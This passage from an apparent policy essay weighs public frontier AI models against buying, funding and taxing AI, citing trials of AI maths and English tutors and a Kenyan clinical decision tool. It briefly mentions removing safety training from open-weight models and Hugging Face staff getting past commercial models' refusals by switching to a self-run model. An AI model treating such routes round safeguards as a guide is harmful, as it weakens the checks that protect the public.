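The Genesis Mission has far more resources. If the companies' $2.5 billion were all computing time, it would amount to 1.25 billion chip hours at an assumed $2 each, about three or four times Fithian's minimum for Astra. The mission spreads its resources over nearly 300 projects, so nobody will use them to train one enormous model. The pressure is more likely to come from politics. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, citing Politico, reports that a start-up called National Compute planned to give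 the mission $100 million of computing credits. One of its founders believes there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. A government that shared this view could easily turn a science programme into a subsidy for new frontier developers.

A public model at the frontier would raise a different problem. Hernández-Cano and colleagues accept that anyone can remove the safety training from a model with public weights, so they relied partly on filtering its training data. That is reasonable for a model that is mediocre at programming, but if they published a model as capable of hacking as Astra, they could never withdraw it. A public frontier model would therefore have to be closed, and would lose much of the transparency that justified the expense.

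### Which public goals need the frontier

Translating official documents and searching parliamentary records do not need a frontier model. For these uses, confidentiality and accuracy matter more than general ability. Liip's tests suggest that accuracy also depends on the software around the model. One wrong answer about Zurich's population came partly from a search tool that failed to pick the newest source.

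Much of the Genesis Mission's science does not obviously need frontier models either. Predicting the structure of RNA or designing an enzyme takes a specialised model and good data, which is often lacking. A simulation of a fusion device depends mainly on physics and measurements from the device. Researchers might work faster if a frontier model wrote their code, but they could start with existing ones.

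Frontier models matter more when an agent has to carry out a long research project by itself, or write and check complicated scientific software. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation but says the model still lags behind other open models as an agent. Testing frontier models for danger also requires access to them, because a weaker model may behave differently. Governments can get that access by law or by agreement, without training their own models.

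Defence against cyberattacks falls in between. Defenders want the most capable model, but they also need one that will not refuse to help. When commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests in July, its staff turned to GLM-5.2, which they could run themselves. A public institution could keep a capable open model ready for such emergencies. For now, this would probably be a company's model, quite possibly a Chinese one, because Apertus is weak at programming.

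A pause on frontier training would therefore delay some of these goals much more than others. It would hardly affect Ticino's translators, and a limit set at Astra's level would still allow a version of Apertus more than 30 times as large. The Berkeley plan would hinder public research more because it restricts chips. The Swiss team and the RNA researchers would both need training chips, and would have to apply for time at one of the plan's internationally governed "scientific preserves".

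## Trials in schools and clinics, and what governments could buy, fund or tax

Schools and clinics mostly use products built on a company's existing AI model rather than training their own, and products built on the same model can have quite different effects. In autumn 2023, researchers gave some students at a Turkish high school one of two maths tutors, both running on GPT-4. Students who used one tutor later did worse on exams than students without AI, while those who used the other did about as well as students without AI. If design matters this much, governments may be able to get more public benefit from AI through what they buy, fund and tax, without stopping anyone from training models.

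### One model, two tutors

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the Turkish trial, which involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes. The school had already put students into classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised alone and then took an exam without laptops or notes. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

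The three groups differed only in what they used during the practice period. One had textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with longer hidden instructions, including one to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

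These are the average scores, using the effects that the researchers estimated:

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, though the data are consistent with an exam loss of anywhere from about 3% to 30%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores, so a school that paid for it would have avoided the harm but seen no measurable gain in learning.

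An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, looks for the cause. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the message students sent most often. If wrong answers had misled students, they should have done worst on exam problems that resembled the ones GPT Base got wrong. The researchers found little sign of this for logical errors, which were far more common than arithmetic errors. They conclude that students mainly used the tool as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. Students had some reason to do so, since practice scores counted towards their grades.

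Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A company could therefore do well selling a tutor that harms learning if buyers judged it by practice scores or user satisfaction. This is the trial's best argument for steering, because a buyer who measured exam results would have rejected GPT Base, while a pause on training new models would have left it on sale.

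Governments would do better to demand good results from AI tutors than to make GPT Tutor's design a general rule. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of studies on AI and learning, describes one in which unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on a later exam without AI by 0.34 standard deviations (SD), while restricted access produced a statistically insignificant gain of 0.13 SD. The SD measures how spread out scores are, and a gain of 0.34 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. By contrast, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform and found that generative AI had reduced both study time and the knowledge that students gained. That study did not assign students at random, but it covered nearly three years of ordinary use.

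### After-school English in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a World Bank programme in nine public schools in Benin City. For six weeks in 2024, students aged about 15 stayed after school for up to twelve 90-minute English sessions. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which was free and ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt that set the chatbot up as a tutor, then walked around the room to keep them on task.

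The team randomly assigned 1,328 volunteers to the programme or a comparison group. Students offered a place scored 0.31 SD higher on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain was 0.24 SD in English alone and 0.21 SD on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year. The school exam result is the most convincing, because nobody designed that exam around the programme.

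The trial compared up to 18 hours of supervised English practice with no extra sessions, so it can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the added time and the teacher. A third group with a teacher and a workbook would have helped. Only about 64% of the students offered a place took the final test, compared with 50% of the others, though the effect remained positive when the team allowed for this. Without the largest school, the effect fell to 0.16 SD and was only marginally significant.

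De Simone and colleagues equate the six weeks with 1.5 to 2 years of normal schooling, and predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD from a full year. The prediction assumes that later sessions would help as much as the early ones, which six weeks of data cannot establish. San Martin and Sajid (2025) checked the paper for the World Bank and reproduced every table and chart. Their check makes a calculation error unlikely but does not supply the missing comparison.

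### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship, treat most patients at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checks the officers' notes during a visit. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the officer may ignore, and red for advice the officer must read before continuing.

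Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, some handled by officers with the tool and some by officers without it. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. It prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. The research team came from Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

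The doctors judged only what officers had written down, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. A week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A randomised trial at the same company's clinics has since tested whether patients benefit. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers access to the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failure within 14 days, the main outcome, affected 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records found that the tool again improved diagnoses, treatment plans and notes.

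NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Before adjustment, the AI group had slightly more failures than the other group, 102 compared with 94. The decrease appears only after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, which is reasonable because the two groups' patients were distributed very differently across the clinics. One of the researchers told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because so few primary care patients have a treatment failure.

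The trial rules out a large benefit within two weeks but not a small one. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts considered about 4% of the advice unsafe or inappropriate. The trial was too small to detect rare harms, and nobody measured whether officers become worse at spotting problems themselves after years of using the tool.

### Newer school trials

These trials all used models that are now well behind the frontier. More recent school trials have produced smaller or less independent results. In *One Click Away*, Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some used the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial maths sessions. Khanmigo coached them without giving answers, much as GPT Tutor did. These students' maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, and the estimated effect of a full year of active participation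 was 0.14 SD.

EdWorkingPapers, which published a draft, links to press reports that students largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers, and that there were "no learning gains". The second claim seems to contradict the paper. Both could be right if the gains came from the website's ordinary exercises, and the paper does say the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice. In that case, the AI tutor added very little.

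Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI found a larger effect in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.258 SD in maths after eight weeks, in a randomised trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Teachers used the chatbot in half of their normal lessons, so extra teaching time does not explain the result, though it might explain the one in Nigeria. But Google makes the product, and eight weeks is short. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, an experiment with more than 6,000 American middle-school students, those with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered a larger share of them correctly.

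Better models might not change these results much. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools results from many studies, found no significant difference between model versions, perhaps because the older versions could already do most of the tasks. It discusses only ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A current model would probably need less help from teachers than GPT-4, which had to be given the solutions to high-school maths problems. A good tutor would then be cheaper to build, though students still might not use it.

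### Paying for measured results

Governments run or pay for most schools and many clinics, so they can influence these products as customers. A purchasing standard sets the conditions a product must meet before a public institution may buy it. For an AI tutor, the most useful condition would be a randomised trial, run by someone other than the supplier, in which students take the final test without AI and the comparison group studies for the same amount of time.

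A large city or a national ministry could run such a trial, though one school could not do it alone. A common rule of thumb for the number of students needed in each group is 16 ÷ *d*², where *d* is the smallest effect, in standard deviations, that the buyer wants to detect reliably. Detecting an effect of 0.3 SD takes about 180 students per group, and 0.1 SD takes 1,600. A trial that assigns whole classes instead of individual students needs more, because classmates tend to resemble one another.

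Time is a bigger problem, because a supplier may change the underlying model before a two-year trial ends. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes one answer, a rapid randomised trial of Medly, a commercial tutor for the science exams that English students take at about 16. An independent team compared Medly with students' usual revision, and sees such short trials as a way to keep learning about a product while it changes. A buyer could ask for a new trial after each major update. Brazão (2026) has registered a larger British trial that uses a standardised maths test and includes a group taught by human tutors. Schools could use that comparison to decide whether to spend money on software or staff.

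The standard is harder to write for clinics. If a trial needs 139,000 patients to detect a change in treatment failures, no supplier of a cheap tool will pay for one. Patients' opinions are a poor substitute for measured outcomes. Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere, probably because they felt they had got what they wanted. A health ministry could base its first purchase on expert ratings of care, then collect outcomes from every clinic that uses the tool until it has enough patients to detect a change.

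Grants suit work that suppliers have little reason to fund, such as writing test questions for a national curriculum or running the trials. The government pays a grant whether or not the product works. Under an advance purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a set quantity at a set price if a product passes a stated test, and pays nothing if none does.

The best-known example dates from 2009, when several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that companies had developed three vaccines, which had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Nobody knows how many of those children would have got a vaccine without the commitment.

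### When a developer would accept the offer

Suppose a ministry promises to buy licences for *N* students if a tutor raises exam scores by a stated amount. Ignoring other sales and the delay before payment, a developer should invest if

*s* × *N* × (*P* − *c*) > *F*

Here *s* is the chance that the product passes, *P* is the price per student, *c* is the cost of serving one student, and *F* is the cost of building and testing the product.

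Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer's upfront cost (*F*) is $12 million, the tutor's chance of passing (*s*) is 40%, the price per licence (*P*) is $30 and the cost of supplying each licence (*c*) is $10. A promise to buy one million licences gives the developer an expected return of 0.4 × 1 million × $20 = $8 million, which doesn't cover the upfront cost. The developer breaks even at 1.5 million licences. A promise to buy two million raises the expected return to $16 million, so the developer invests. The ministry then pays $60 million if the tutor passes and nothing if it fails.

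The offer could easily become too weak to attract the developer. If the ministry makes the test harder and the chance of passing falls to 25%, the expected return on two million licences drops to $10 million and the developer stays away. If the test stays the same but the developer sees a one-in-five chance that the next government will cancel the promise, the expected return drops to $12.8 million, which is barely enough. A binding contract would therefore be worth much more to the developer than a minister's announcement.

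The ministry can also pay too much. GPT Tutor was largely a set of instructions and teachers' notes. If a company already had something similar and needed only $1 million for a trial, a promise to buy just over 125,000 licences would be enough. Large commitments make more sense for products that are expensive to develop, such as a diagnostic tool that needs new medical data.

### The tax on people and the tax on software

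Taxes affect whether employers buy AI to help their staff or to replace them. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on software and equipment was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax law, mainly because companies could deduct the cost of these purchases quickly.

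As a simplified example, suppose a job costs $100 before tax if a person does it and $110 if software does. A 25.5% tax on labor raises the first cost to $125.50, and a 5% tax on software raises the second to $115.50. The employer then chooses the software, although it uses more of society's resources than the person would.

In the three economists' model, moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best one would raise employment by about 4%. The exact figure deserves little weight because it is a model estimate that predates chatbots. The imbalance in the tax system is better established, and Congress made the fast deductions for equipment permanent in 2025.

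In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed equal tax rates on employing people and on owning equipment or algorithms, and public funding for research on technology that makes workers more productive. They also wanted government experts to advise on whether such technology was good enough for public schools and health programmes, which is close to a purchasing standard. AI Consult is this kind of technology, because it helps clinical officers and leaves every decision to them.

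Equal rates would be easier to administer than a special tax on automation, because tax officials would not have to decide which software replaces people. The same GPT-4 subscription can replace some workers and help others. But lower taxes on labour would cost a government a lot of revenue, which it would have to raise elsewhere.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests more direct support, including wage insurance for people forced into lower-paid jobs and tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, perhaps paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. He accepts that such policies are inefficient but expects faster growth to pay for them. The tax incentives would be especially wasteful, since they would also reward employers that never planned to lay anyone off. Amodei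 sells the technology that might cause the layoffs, so his willingness to see companies like his taxed counts somewhat in his favour.

### Bad choices and disappointing results at scale

Governments often buy technology badly. In 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called Ed, for which it had paid about $3 million, and switched it off within months when the supplier ran into financial trouble. Under an advance commitment, the district would have owed nothing until the chatbot worked. But such a commitment would not protect a ministry that chose the wrong test, such as one based on practice scores, which GPT Base would have passed.

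Letting teachers and doctors choose for themselves, instead of having a government choose, is also not a very good option here, because they would rely on much the same impressions as users in the studies. Students misjudged what they had learned, and every clinical officer with the tool who answered Penda's survey said it had improved care, though the later trial could not find a benefit to patients.

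The evidence that gains from pilots shrink at scale is stronger. The gains in Tennessee were about a quarter of those in Nigeria or Sierra Leone, though the comparison is rough because the countries and tests differ. In Nigeria, students attended 72% of the sessions, and the World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* attributes the absences to flooding, teacher strikes and after-school jobs. A national programme would face the same problems without a research team to help.

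Penda's experience suggests that support for staff matters a lot. In the first weeks of the earlier study, the tool reduced treatment errors by a statistically insignificant 4%, and officers often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then fixed faults in the tool and worked with staff to increase its use, and the reduction grew to 13%. A government should therefore budget for training as well as licences, and expand a programme in stages so that it can stop if the effect disappears. A small effect may still be worthwhile if the product is cheap. De Simone and colleagues cite a review in which the median education trial in poorer countries raised scores by only 0.10 standard deviations.

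### Who keeps the gains

The developer of the model used in Kenya earned very little from it, though public money for AI products could still mostly enrich suppliers elsewhere. GPT-4o cost $0.04 per patient, so a network with 1,000 visits a day would pay about $14,600 a year. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, which more than covered the cost of the model but not the wages of the people who built and maintained the tool.

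Penda also designed AI Consult to work with any model, so it can switch if OpenAI raises its prices. A school system that let a supplier keep the lesson guides and student records would find it much harder to change suppliers. Buyers can use the contract to secure ownership of both and cap the price in later years.

The gains may also be uneven among users. In Nigeria, students from better-off families and those who already had higher marks benefited more, possibly because some of the poorest had hardly used a computer before. A purchasing standard could require separate results for poorer students, which the Medly trial planned to report.

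### The same model can still be dangerous

None of these measures makes a model safer. The instructions that turned GPT-4 into a careful tutor did not change its weights, so a criminal could use the same model to write fraudulent emails. A government that bought only excellent AI tutors and medical tools would still need other rules to address cyberattacks and loss of control.

In his essay, Amodei supports binding safety tests for frontier models but wants faster approval for medicines developed with AI, because a drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory process. Regulators could decide now, for example, what evidence they would need before accepting an AI prediction of toxicity in place of some animal tests. Treating models and medicines separately makes sense, although it also suits Amodei's company, which would like to sell to drug makers.

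Public buyers can also choose a weaker model when it is good enough. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast. It considered speed more important than the better reasoning of slower models, because advice is hard to act on if it arrives after the officer has explained the treatment. If developers had stopped training larger models in 2024, neither that tool nor the tutors in Turkey and Nigeria would have been any worse.

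A government could go further and buy only from developers whose frontier models have passed safety tests. Large contracts would give it some influence, but even the $60 million in the example would matter little to a company worth a trillion dollars. The condition would also have to cover models the developer never sells, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.
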